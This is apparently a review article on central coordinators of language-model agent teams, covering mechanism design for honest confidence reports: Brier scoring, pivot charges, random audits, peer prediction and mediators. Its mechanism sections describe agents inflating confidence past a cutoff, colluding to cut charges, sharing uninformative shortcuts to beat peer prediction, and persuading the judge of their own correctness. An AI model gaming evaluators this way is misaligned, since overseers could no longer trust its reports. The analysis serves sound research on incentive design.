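# Central coordinators that evaluate and mediate groups of language-model agents

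## What a central coordinator does

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task by choosing an action, such as a web search or a database query, reading the result and choosing again. Developers often run several such agents on one problem. A central coordinator is an agent that receives the other agents' messages and decides what happens with them. Researchers and developers also call it an orchestrator, a manager or a meta-agent. Peer agents are the agents under or beside the coordinator, and they have no authority over one another.

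Suppose a company's database has started timing out. Three agents each investigate one suspected cause by running queries. Agent A finds a frequent query that reads a whole table because an index is missing, and reports a confidence of 0.8 that this is a cause. Agent B finds transactions waiting for each other's locks and reports 0.6. Agent C has weaker evidence of a backlog of dead rows and reports 0.4. The repair step can address only two causes. The coordinator reads the three messages, scores each by its stated confidence, ranks them, and passes on only A's and B's findings.

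The numbers are illustrative, but the workflow is a smaller version of the one in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is based on 50 failures in PostgreSQL, a common database system. Six specialist agents ran diagnostic queries, exchanged findings for two rounds and then competed for two places. The coordinator picks the arrangement *a* that maximises the sum of *x_j(a) · r_j* over all agents, where *r_j* is agent *j*'s report and *x_j(a)* is the value of the place that the arrangement gives it, or zero if it gets none. With two places, the coordinator simply takes the two highest reports in order.

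The coordinator sees only an agent's report, which can differ from the agent's belief, the probability it would assign on its own evidence. If C still believes 0.4 but reports 0.7, it displaces B even though nothing about the database has changed.

### The powers a coordinator may hold

A central coordinator decides which agent does which task. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026) divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to start a new agent, which agent gets each task, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. A program that only starts agents and hands out tasks is a dispatcher, which can work from a queue without evaluating the results.

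A coordinator that scores messages is an evaluator. In the database task, the score is the agent's own stated confidence. *DarkForest* (2026), a method for combining the answers of agents that work separately, also weighs each agent's past reliability and how far the agents depend on one another, so it does more than count votes. An evaluator can also read the content itself. Huh and Mohapatra (2025), in *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, showed one language model everything that each player in a game had seen and written, and had it rate the players' behaviour from 0 to 10. A language model that scores outputs or chooses among them is called a judge. A judge is not always a coordinator; one that grades finished answers for a benchmark, for example, directs no agents.

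Once the coordinator has scores, it can select some messages and drop the rest, as happened to agent C's message, or merge them by a vote or a weighted synthesis. It may also have the right to overrule an agent. Merging does not always involve judgement, though. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested one design in which an aggregator joins the agents' outputs end to end without comparing or evaluating them.

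After an agent reports, a coordinator may also assign it a transfer, meaning a reward or a charge. The rule for setting the transfer can determine whether the agent benefits from reporting honestly. The mechanism designer is whoever sets the rules and payoffs under which the agents act. This is often a human researcher, but it can be a model. A coordinator that computes transfers from a formula its developers wrote applies a mechanism but does not design it. Huh and Mohapatra gave the designer's role to a separate language model, which read every player's context and could add statements to one player's prompt or to everyone's, and change the number of rounds in which the players could talk. It could not change the payoffs; the researchers left that to future work.

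Besides judging agents, a coordinator can act for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) defined a mediator as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and that responds to their messages according to a rule set in advance. An agent that declines plays for itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offered language models mediators whose full plan the players could read beforehand. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each of two players earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A mediator's plan can also be learned rather than written by a human. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trained a mediator, alongside the agents,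 to raise the group's welfare.

By this definition, the database coordinator is an evaluator but not a mediator, because it disposed of C's finding without asking and C had no way to opt out. This difference is easy to miss because people use "mediate" for anything that stands between two parties, and "orchestrator" for both dispatchers and evaluators.

### Four team structures

Kim and colleagues sort teams into four structures by who may send messages to whom, which is a separate question from what powers a coordinator holds. The table gives the number of links for five peer agents, with any coordinator or aggregator counted separately.

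| Structure | Who may message whom | Links with five peer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each agent sends its output to an aggregator; no agent hears from another | 5, one-way |
| Centralised | Each agent exchanges messages with the coordinator only | 5, two-way |
| Decentralised | Every agent exchanges messages with every other; there is no coordinator | 10, two-way |
| Hybrid | Each agent exchanges messages with the coordinator, and some also with each other | 5, plus up to 10 between peers |

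In a decentralised group, each pair of agents needs a link, so *n* agents need *n(n − 1)/2* links. Twenty agents need 190 links to reach one another directly but 20 to reach a coordinator, and the gap widens quickly as the group grows. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test environment for agents that each hold part of the information, counts each direction separately and so uses *n(n − 1)*, which gives 20 for five agents.

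The computation a team uses depends as much on the number of rounds as on the number of links between agents. If each of *n* agents takes up to *k* steps per round, a centralised team that runs for *r* rounds makes on the order of *r · n · k* calls to a model, and a decentralised team that debates for *d* rounds makes on the order of *d · n · k*. In Kim and colleagues' runs, the centralised teams had slightly more coordination overhead (extra computation relative to a single agent) than the decentralised ones. Because a centralised team is arranged as a star, every message passes through the coordinator, which can stop or correct an agent's error before it spreads. The coordinator is also a bottleneck, and its own errors reach the whole team.

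The structure also doesn't determine how much authority the coordinator has. Kim and colleagues list separately how the orchestrator combines outputs, whether it can override an agent, whether memory carries over between rounds and what ends the process. Two teams can therefore have the same five links even if one hub only forwards tasks and the other decides which agents' work to keep.

### What an incentive is for a language model

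The terms "reward" and "charge" come from economics, where people want money. It is less obvious what a language model would gain. Researchers use "incentive" for at least three arrangements, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

The simplest incentive is a payoff stated in the prompt. The agent reads that it will earn three points for one action and one point for another, and perhaps that it should maximise its total. It receives nothing, and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, don't change. Any effect comes from the model's tendency to follow instructions and to reason as a player in that position would. Most game experiments with language models work this way. They can show how a model responds to a described payoff, but not what it would do in a deployment where the prompt contains no payoffs.

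When rewards are used in training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights after each attempt so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. Huh and Mohapatra gave their models +1 for a correct answer to a question about the game and −1 for a wrong one, and used the central evaluator's ratings in the same training process. These rewards can shape behaviour without appearing in any prompt. Training on the evaluator's ratings also makes its errors more serious, because behaviour that it overrates becomes more frequent.

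The coordinator also selects among agents' messages, and an agent whose messages it picks gets more influence on the result and may get more work later. Zhou and colleagues model this as a benefit of being chosen, which could represent exposure, routing credit or a quota of future queries. How much this benefit matters depends on whether the agent lasts long enough to receive it. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what agents may spend, points out that developers usually create a language-model agent for one task and then discard it, which leaves no lasting agent to sanction. In such systems, selection more plausibly affects whatever persists, such as a prompt that the developer keeps because its agents get picked, or a company that sells access to an agent and wants the traffic. Zhou and colleagues' theory avoids the issue by assuming that each agent optimizes only for the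 current round.

None of this would matter much if a shared goal were enough. All three database agents have the same instruction, to find out why the database is failing, and it is natural to ask why they should need any incentive beyond it. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the payoff of an agent with mixed motives as

*u = α · v_self + (1 − α) · v_col*

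where *v_self* is what the agent gets for itself, *v_col* is what the team gets, and *α*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the private part. In the database task, let *v_self* be 1 if the coordinator selects the agent and 0 otherwise, and let *v_col* be the expected number of true causes among the two passed on. Suppose also that all three agents' beliefs are accurate. If everyone is honest, A and B go forward and the team's payoff is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. If C exaggerates and displaces B, it is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. Exaggeration costs the team 0.2 and brings C a private gain of 1, so it pays C whenever *α* exceeds 0.2 · (1 − *α*), that is, whenever *α* is above one sixth. A small private stake is enough, because C bears only part of the loss but collects the whole gain from being selected.

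An agent can acquire that stake without anyone intending it. A developer may have trained it on whether its own contributions were accepted, or the prompt may mention that only selected findings count. The argument requires only that the model's reports shift when selection is worth something, whether or not the model wants anything. If *α* is zero, the agents have no reason to exaggerate and form an ordinary cooperative team. The team can still fail, because an agent may sincerely assign a probability of 0.7 to a cause that deserves 0.4. Zhou and colleagues treat this miscalibration as a separate problem, and a payment rule that makes honest reporting the best policy does not by itself correct a mistaken belief.

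### From contract nets to coding agents

Handing out work by negotiation is much older than language models. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of computers that distributed tasks by announcement, bid and award. In his simulated example, a network of sensors maps vehicle traffic over a large area. A processing node, acting as manager, broadcasts a task and states the equipment and location a bidder must have. Sensor nodes reply with their positions and lists of their sensors, and the manager awards contracts to a set that covers its area. The selection is mutual, because each sensor node bids to the nearest manager it has heard from. Smith meant this as an alternative to central control. Any node could temporarily act as manager or contractor, and a contractor could split up its task and become the manager of the parts.

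Language-model versions keep the procedure but tend to fix the roles. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which a manager agent announces the task, contractor agents bid, the manager picks a winner, and the winner reports back. Smith's sensors bid with facts about their position and equipment, but these agents send an estimated completion time, the resources they need, and their confidence. Honest reporting became a problem for this kind of system because the manager has no other source for an agent's confidence.

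The first wave of language-model teams dates from 2023. In multi-agent debate, several models answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own, and some versions added another model as a judge to decide the outcome. AutoGen was a general framework for building applications from conversations between agents. MetaGPT copied the division of labour in a software company, with agents in roles its designers had chosen beforehand, such as project manager, architect and developer.

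In 2026 the coordinator often decides for itself how many agents to start and what each should do. The Chinese company Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train the coordinator in its Kimi K2.5 system to run up to 100 sub-agents, and K2.6 raised the limit to 300, according to company figures that Chenchen Zhang collected. Programming is the most visible use. Anthropic released a test version of Claude Code Projects on 17 September. *Orchestration Is the Easy Part of an Agent Fleet* (Churchill, 2026) describes how one long-running conversation in Projects splits a goal into parts, gives each part to a separate session with its own copy of the code, and reviews the results. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that Groth, a developer, set up by hand in OpenAI's Codex, with one orchestrator per project that is not allowed to build anything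 itself. Both coordinators assign work and follow it up, but neither pays its agents or acts on their behalf. A coordinator is not always worth its cost. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lingming Zhang, 2026) found that, on randomly drawn programming tasks, delegating to parallel sub-agents raised the share of hidden tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at up to 3.8 times the cost of a single agent, though the gain was larger on hard tasks.

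## What theory guarantees about honest reports and delegation

### The coordinator as an employer

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose knowledge or conduct the principal cannot fully observe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) treats the coordinator as the principal and the models below it as the agents. The coordinator may lack information that an agent has, such as how little evidence agent C has in the database task, a problem called adverse selection. It may also be unable to tell how hard an agent worked, for example whether the agent ran ten queries or ran one and guessed, which is called moral hazard. The agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets.

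Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a gold mine. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and the chance of the larger find is two in three if the worker works hard and one in three if the worker idles. The employer sees the gold but not the effort. On a fixed wage the worker idles, and because the worker in this example cannot leave, the wage falls to zero and the employer expects $1,000. If the employer instead promises $100 for a large find and nothing for a small one, the worker has reason to work hard, and the expected profit rises to about $1,433. The bonus encourages effort the employer cannot see by rewarding a result that effort makes more likely, and a coordinator can use transfers to agents in the same way.

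Rauba and colleagues defend treating software this way, even though a developer can log everything an agent does, on the grounds that checking intermediate work takes substantial resources and that much of that work stays out of the coordinator's view. A sub-agent reads material that never enters the coordinator's context window (the text a model can take in at once), nobody can readily interpret its weights, and its stated reasons may leave out much of its reasoning. A coordinator that read every query result would also lose much of the benefit of delegating.

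Honest reports help the coordinator make better decisions. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) proved that a set of reports supports the best possible decision in every problem only if each agent makes the effort to observe and then reports what it saw, either plainly or in a fixed one-to-one code. If an agent reports two different observations in the same way, the coordinator loses information that it would need for some decision.

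### Paying for accurate probabilities

Suppose that an agent's report affects nothing except its pay. The agent states a probability *r* that its finding is correct. Someone later establishes the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the finding is correct and 0 if it is not, and the coordinator pays

*S = 1 − (r − y)²*

This is the Brier score, written so that higher is better. An agent that believes its finding is correct with probability *q* expects to receive

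*q · [1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q) · [1 − r²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²*

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when *r = q*. An agent with a belief of 0.60 expects 0.76 if it reports 0.60 and 0.7564 if it reports 0.66. The difference, 0.0036, is the square of the 0.06 exaggeration.

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the truthful one, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. Some reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. Suppose the coordinator scores a reported probability *r* as *1 − |r − y|*, where *y* is 1 if the finding is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that thinks a finding is 60% likely to be true expects 0.52 from reporting 0.6 and 0.60 from reporting 1. To maximize its expected score, an agent would report 1 for any finding it thought more likely true than false.

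The Brier score also gives an agent some incentive to investigate. An agent that has no evidence about a cause, and so assigns it a probability of 0.5, has an expected score of 0.75. If a few queries would move that probability to either 0.9 or 0.1, running them raises the expected score to 0.91. If the effort of running them outweighs this gain of 0.16, the agent does better to skip them and honestly report 0.5. The designer can multiply the score by a weight *η* to make the effort worthwhile, but has to know roughly how large a reward the effort requires.

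### Why a cutoff makes exaggeration pay

A coordinator asks agents for their confidence so that it can act on the answer, and an agent may have a stake in what the coordinator does. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if the forecaster reports too high a chance of rain. Under a proper scoring rule, exaggerating the chance of rain slightly lowers the forecaster's expected score, but the forecaster is related to the hall's owner and may gain more from the booking than the exaggeration loses.

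Agents can also gain by exaggerating when they compete for a place. Suppose there is one place, an agent believes 0.60, and a rival has reported 0.65. Selection is worth 0.10 to the agent, in the same units as its score. If the agent reports honestly, the coordinator picks the rival. If it reports 0.66, it gains 0.10 from selection and loses 0.0036 in expected score, for a net gain of 0.0964.

However large the penalty weight *η*, an agent close enough to the cutoff still gains by exaggerating. Zhou and colleagues show that exaggerating by *d* to cross the cutoff benefits an agent whenever the selection benefit *b* exceeds *η · d²*. The agent gets the full benefit as soon as its report crosses the cutoff, while the penalty grows from zero with the square of the distance. With *η* = 1, even an agent that believes 0.34 gains by exaggerating past the cutoff. Deterring an agent at 0.60 from reporting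 0.66 would take an *η* of about 28. An agent at 0.64 could then still report 0.651 with almost no penalty, and stopping it would take an *η* above 800.

Boutilier finds that keeping the cutoff secret weakens agents' incentive to exaggerate but does not remove it. Suppose an agent thinks the cutoff is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Raising its report by *d* then brings an expected benefit of *0.10 · d* and an expected penalty of *d²*, so its best choice is *d* = 0.05. With a secret cutoff, nearly every agent exaggerates slightly, instead of a few agents exaggerating a lot.

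### Three repairs

The most direct fix is to take back the benefit of being selected. If selection is worth 0.10, the coordinator deducts 0.10 from the transfer of whichever agent it selects. This leaves the agent with only its score, so honesty is best again. Boutilier proved that, in his model, a payment rule makes honest reporting optimal if and only if it consists of a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. The expert doesn't need to know in advance how the principal will decide, as long as the principal promises to make the deduction for any decision.

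But deductions can drive an agent away. An expert may prefer to say nothing if she expects the principal to choose well for her without a forecast. To prevent this, the payment must leave her at least as well off as her favourite decision would, which can be expensive when her interests conflict with the principal's. Boutilier therefore advises principals to ask experts whose stake in the decision is small or well aligned with their own, or whom they can require to answer. A developer can require its own sub-agents to report, but not agents that belong to other companies.

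Cancelling the benefit makes honesty the better strategy, but only by a thin margin. In the example, the agent loses only 0.0036 by exaggerating, which it could easily overlook if its payoff estimates were a little off. Zhou and colleagues' Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism (APSM) widens the margin by adding two terms. The coordinator credits a selected agent with the value of its finding if the finding proves correct, and charges it for the value the other agents lose because it is present. This pivot charge goes back to the economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves in the early 1970s. To compute it, the coordinator works out the best total the other agents could have reached without this one, then subtracts the total they reach with it present. Both totals are based on the other agents' own reports.

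Suppose there is one place and a rival at 0.65. The exaggerating agent is charged 0.65 because the others could have had that much without it and get nothing when it takes the place. It believes its finding is correct with probability 0.60, so it expects a credit of 0.60 and a profit of 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05 before the score penalty. If it reported honestly, it would not be selected and would pay nothing. If its belief were 0.70 instead, an honest report would win it the place at a charge of 0.65, for an expected profit of 0.05. This resembles an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid.

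The next table compares the agent's total expected payoff under each rule, with *η* = 1.

| Payment rule | Honest report, 0.60 | Inflated report, 0.66 | Gain from inflating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, report does not affect selection | 0.7600 | 0.7564 | −0.0036 |
| Brier score plus selection worth 0.10 | 0.7600 | 0.8564 | +0.0964 |
| Selection benefit cancelled | 0.7600 | 0.7564 | −0.0036 |
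| Benefit cancelled, outcome credit and pivot charge added | 0.7600 | 0.7064 | −0.0536 |

The same calculation applies when there are several places. If C exaggerates in the database task and displaces B, it is charged B's 0.6 and expects a credit of only 0.4, provided the two places are worth the same. C's expected loss of 0.2 equals what the team loses when C's finding goes forward instead of B's, so the charge makes C bear the damage it would otherwise leave to the team.

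All of this requires checking whether each finding was correct, which may be slow or expensive. APSM's remaining component is random checking, in which the coordinator audits agent *i* with probability *ε* and divides any payment that depends on the outcome by *ε*. If *ε* is 0.1, a payment that would be 0.76 under constant checking becomes 7.6 in about one round in ten and zero in the rest. The average payment doesn't change, so neither does the best report, but the variance of the payments grows roughly in proportion to *1/ε*.

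The draw has to take place after the reports come in, at a rate that does not depend on them, or an agent could influence its own chance of being checked. It must also cover the agents that the coordinator passed over, since they are scored too. For the database, an engineer would sometimes have to establish whether agent C's discarded cause was real, which is feasible. Checking is much harder if the agents propose plans, because a plan that nobody carries out has no outcome. Boutilier's model avoids this difficulty because the weekend's weather can be observed wherever the mayor holds her ceremony.

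### The theorem and its premises

Put together, the transfer to agent *i* is

*T_i = −G_i − p_i + (z_i / ε_i) · [x_i · y_i + η · S(r_i, y_i)]*

Here *G_i* is the agent's benefit from the coordinator's choice, *p_i* is the pivot charge, and *z_i* is 1 if the coordinator audits the agent and 0 otherwise. As before, *x_i* is the value of the place the agent gets. Zhou and colleagues prove that, whatever the other agents report, agent *i* maximises its expected utility only by reporting *r_i = q_i*, and that any other report lowers that utility by at least *η · (r_i − q_i)²*.

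The proof is short. The agent receives *G_i* from the selection and loses it again in the transfer. Its remaining expected payoff is

*x_i · q_i + Σ x_j · r_j − H_i + η · (expected score)*

where the sum runs over the other agents and *H_i* is the total they could have reached without agent *i*. The agent's report has no influence on *H_i*. The first two terms are the very sum the coordinator maximises, except that they contain the agent's belief where the coordinator has its report. By reporting its belief, the agent makes the coordinator maximise the agent's own payoff. Several reports may lead to the same selection, and among those the Brier score singles out the truthful one.

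This guarantee is strong because an agent does not have to guess whether the others are honest. Its scope depends on its assumptions, some of which are much safer than others.

The coordinator has to know what selection is worth to each agent, in the same units as the transfers. This is plausible for exposure or query quotas that the platform itself hands out, but not for a company that wants its agent picked for the publicity. Any benefit that the coordinator fails to deduct brings the cutoff problem back, and Zhou and colleagues show that no finite *η* prevents it. Small errors do limited damage, though. Boutilier proved that if the principal knows each benefit to within *δ*, an expert can gain at most *2δ* by misreporting, and that such experts misreport near the principal's point of indifference, where a wrong choice does little harm.

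The pivot charge also helps when the coordinator underestimates the value of selection. Suppose the underestimate is 0.01. If only the score penalizes exaggeration, an agent gains by overtaking a rival up to 0.10 ahead, since 0.10² = 0.01. With the pivot charge, the agent also loses the full difference, so it gains only if the rival is less than about 0.0099 ahead. A single exaggerator among honest agents therefore lowers the coordinator's objective by less than the benefit the coordinator failed to deduct.

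The theorem also assumes that agents are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. An agent whose satisfaction grew with the square root of its payment would hedge. If it believed an event had a probability of 0.80, its best report under a plain Brier score would be about 0.74. Infrequent audits add to the risk by concentrating the payment in a few rounds. It is unclear what attitude to risk, if any, one should ascribe to a language model, and training could plausibly instil different ones.

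The theory also assumes that agents consider only the current task. If the coordinator records which agents it has selected and favours them later, an agent may accept a loss of 0.0536 now to get more work in future. The designer could in principle include that future work in *G_i* and deduct it, but would then need to predict its value.

A more serious gap is that the theory treats the agent's answer as fixed before it reports, whereas in practice an agent chooses what to claim. Under the Brier score, an honest agent with a belief of 0.60 expects a score of 0.76, while one with a belief of 0.99 expects 0.9901, so an agent can raise its expected score by submitting safe claims. A database agent could report that the server was under load at the time of the failure, which is almost certainly true but of little use to the repair step. The outcome credit makes this worse if the check tests only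 whether the finding is correct. Zhou and colleagues leave such strategic answers to future work.

These guarantees also leave out collusion, to which pivot charges are vulnerable. Suppose three agents with beliefs of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.50 compete for one place, and one company owns the top two. If everyone is honest, the winner pays 0.60. If the company's other agent lowers its report to 0.50, the winner pays only 0.50, so the company saves 0.10 and gives up 0.01 in expected score. The best agent still wins here, but the coordinator has a false report and collects less. The transfers also need not add up to zero, which is a real expense if they are money but harmless if they are internal points.

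Even honest reports do not ensure a good choice. The coordinator maximises a sum of separate values, so it would forward two findings even if they described the same missing index. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the coordinator's choice is worth at most *2ζ* less than the best one if this sum misstates the true value of any selection by at most *ζ*. An agent must also be able to work out its best report. When *η* is 1, an agent whose expected payoff is within 0.01 of the maximum may still be off by as much as 0.10 in its report. The language models that Zhou and colleagues tested came close to honest reports under APSM when a tool listed the expected payoff of each possible report.

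Finally, somebody other than the agent has to decide whether the finding was correct. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, examines what happens if the adviser's text can sway the verdict on which its pay depends. This is a realistic worry if the coordinator reads a persuasive report and then, perhaps in the same call to the model, judges whether it was right. Let *γ* be the amount an adviser gains from honesty when the verdict is independent, *D* its stake in the decision itself, *L* the most that a change of verdict can alter its pay, and *ε* (unrelated to the audit rate above) the largest shift in the verdict's probabilities that its text can cause. Honest advice survives if

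*γ > D + 2Lε*

If the verdict can change the pay by up to 1 and the text can shift the verdict's probabilities by two percentage points, the margin can shrink by 0.04. That would eliminate the 0.0036 margin that the Brier score alone provides in the earlier example.

Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's fixed stake in the decision, but they cannot fix a judge that the adviser's report can sway, because *γ* and *L* grow together. Della Penna proposes two remedies. The first is to settle a random share of cases against an independent reference, which lowers the leakage in proportion to that share. The second is to build the evaluator so that the adviser's report can barely affect its verdict. The report may still influence the coordinator's decision, which is the purpose of asking for it.

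### When nobody can check the answer

Some tasks have no outcome to audit. For these, peer prediction, a set of methods from economics and computer science, pays agents according to how their reports compare with one another's. In the simplest version, called output agreement, an agent earns 1 if its report matches another agent's and 0 otherwise.

Suppose two agents each inspect a piece of code and report whether it has a security flaw. Half of all pieces have one, and a careful inspection gives the right answer 80% of the time, independently for each agent. If both inspect and report honestly, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If one agent reversed its answer while the other stayed honest, they would agree only 32% of the time. Honest reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only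 its own behaviour.

Honest reporting is not the only equilibrium. If both agents always answer "flawed", they agree every time and earn 1 instead of 0.68 without reading the code. Neither agent has a reason to change its answer alone, and the coordinator learns nothing from their reports. Every peer-prediction scheme allows uninformative equilibria of this kind because it can reward agreement but cannot measure accuracy.

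Later schemes tried to make honesty the equilibrium with the highest reward. One of them rewards two agents for their rate of agreement minus the rate expected by chance, given how often each uses each answer on other tasks. Two agents that always say "flawed" would then earn 1 − 1 = 0, and honest ones 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. But Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, found a general way around such corrections. Real agents notice more than one thing about an object, so they can base their answers on a feature unrelated to its quality. In the code example, both could answer "flawed" whenever the file has an even number of lines. They would agree every time, use each answer half the time, and earn 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest work.

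Gao and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable for any scheme that uses only the agents' reports, requires no prior knowledge of how the agents' observations are distributed, and works for any group of three or more. For each such scheme, there is a setting where inspection takes effort and every agent prefers a shared, uninformative shortcut to honest work. The scheme cannot distinguish which of several shared signals it is rewarding. Two copies of one language model seem especially likely to find such a shortcut without communicating, since they will tend to respond to the same surface features in the same way.

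The results change when the coordinator has some trusted evaluations. In the running example from Gao and colleagues' paper, students grade each other's essays and a teaching assistant can mark a small sample. The paper compares two ways to use these marks. In both, the coordinator checks some reports against trusted ones. For the rest, it either uses peer prediction or pays a constant amount regardless of what the peers said.

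In the code example, suppose a careful inspection costs an agent 0.06, the trusted evaluator is always right, and a matching report earns 1. An honest agent matches the evaluator 80% of the time, and an agent that uses the line-count trick matches it 50% of the time. If unchecked reports earn constant pay, effort is worthwhile once *p · (0.8 − 0.5)* reaches 0.06, where *p* is the share of reports checked. Checking 20% is therefore enough, regardless of what other agents do. If the coordinator instead uses output agreement for unchecked reports, agents that all use the trick still earn 1 on each of those reports. Honest work then earns the group more than the trick only when the coordinator checks at least about 61% of reports.

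Peer comparison does harm here because it rewards each agent for staying with the group, so the whole group has to be drawn away from the shortcut. Gao and colleagues proved that adding peer prediction never lowers the required share of checks when the shortcut is an equilibrium and would pay more than honesty if there were no checks or effort costs. They showed that the universal schemes they knew of meet this condition, under mild assumptions about the scoring. The result assumes that trusted evaluations are unbiased and that effort helps an agent match them. It also assumes that payments cost the designer nothing, which fits grades and points better than money.

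Han and colleagues designed a peer-prediction mechanism that starts with no knowledge of how the agents' observations relate, estimates this from their reports round by round, and cuts its payments as the estimates improve. With high probability, honest reporting remains each agent's best choice throughout, and the excess cost grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, which they prove is the best possible rate. However, honesty is guaranteed to be an agent's best choice only if all the others are honest, so the agents could still all take the same shortcut. Han and colleagues also note that no peer-prediction scheme without prior knowledge can prevent all agents from swapping their labels, so that "flawed" means "sound" in every report.

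A coordinator that cannot observe outcomes might instead score each agent against the group's final conclusion. Della Penna shows that, in a standard model of agents with overlapping information, this method's reward for honesty shrinks exponentially as the overlap grows. Scoring each agent against a conclusion drawn without its own report avoids this decline but does not stop the agents from colluding.

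### Handing over the decision

So far the coordinator has needed its agents to report truthfully. A mediator addresses a different problem, which is that agents that know all the facts may still choose selfishly and all end up worse off. The mediator can change this by offering to act for them, without paying them.

Tewolde and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which both players earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the cooperator 0. A mediator then gives each player a third option, so a player can cooperate, defect or delegate. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for the delegator if only one does. The table shows what a player earns from each option against each choice by the other.

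| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Mutual delegation is therefore an equilibrium, and both players get the cooperative payoff. Delegating never earns less than defecting, so a player who is unsure what the other will do has good reason to delegate.

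Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, however, because a player facing a defector earns 1 whether it defects or delegates. The mediator makes cooperation possible for selfish players but does not guarantee it. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, language models with mediators gained most of the difference between the all-defect payoff and the cooperative one.

The mediator must defect for a player who delegates alone. If it cooperated for anyone who delegated, the other player could defect and earn 3, and players would stop delegating. Economists have also studied weaker mediators that only recommend actions, but these would not work here because a player who is told to cooperate still earns more by defecting. As Ivanov and colleagues point out, an agent can decline to delegate, but it cannot delegate and then secretly act otherwise.

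The example generalises to any game with finitely many players and actions in which some combination of actions gives every player strictly more than an equilibrium does. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, with a suitable mediator, rational players can achieve the better payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan remains its best choice at every point in the game, even after someone has deviated. The mediator plays the better combination if everybody delegates and the old equilibrium otherwise. A player who stays out therefore gets at most its old payoff, which is lower than its payoff from delegating with everyone else. The ideas behind the proof were already known, and Tewolde and colleagues extended them to a setting where the players propose the mediators and vote on them.

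Monderer and Tennenholtz showed that a mediator to which agents can only say that they delegate can achieve every outcome that a mediator accepting detailed messages can achieve when all agents delegate. They also showed that for every symmetric game, where the players are interchangeable, there is a mediator that makes the outcome with the highest total welfare an equilibrium.

There is no such guarantee in asymmetric games. If the current equilibrium gives two players 1 each and the outcome with the highest total gives them 10 and 0, the second player will not delegate, and the mediator has no money to compensate it. A coordinator that can set transfers might solve this case, which is one reason to analyze its power to pay agents separately from its power to act for them.

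The fallback can also hurt the agents that delegate. It doesn't in the prisoner's dilemma, where the action that punishes an outsider is also the best one for the delegator. But *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a game of restaurant reservations in which a punishing mediator sends all delegating agents to the restaurant that the one outsider has chosen. The restaurant overflows, and the outsider and many of the delegating agents will probably go hungry. In theory the mediator never has to carry out this threat, because every agent delegates, but it will have to if agents sometimes make mistakes.

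Another limit is that an ordinary equilibrium protects only against one agent leaving at a time. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in a stronger kind, which also withstands groups that leave together. Ivanov and colleagues left this stronger kind out of their method for training mediators because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents, and 20 agents can already form more than a million.

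Above all, these results assume that the mediator follows its rule and that the players know the rule beforehand. Suppose a player suspects that, once both have delegated, the mediator may favour the partner by cooperating for the player and defecting for the partner. If the mediator follows its rule with probability *t*, delegating alongside the partner gives the player an average payoff of *2t*, while defecting without the mediator gives 1. Delegating is therefore better only if the player thinks the mediator is more likely than not to follow its rule.

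## Experiments in which agents are paid for their reports

### Two places for six agents

The theorem behind APSM describes what a calculating agent would do, so Zhou and colleagues tested what language models do by having six agents compete for two places. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model. The main task had 200 web queries. For each query, the agents found documents and stated their confidence in them, and the coordinator used documents only from the two most confident agents. The second task used the 50 database failures.

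Zhou and colleagues needed a baseline for judging whether each report was honest, so before mentioning any payoff, they had each agent give its answer, its evidence and a confidence, and they stored all three. They used the stored confidence as the agent's belief in every later condition, so that an agent could not appear more honest in one condition merely because it had found better evidence there. This confidence is still only a number that the model wrote, and they call it a proxy for belief.

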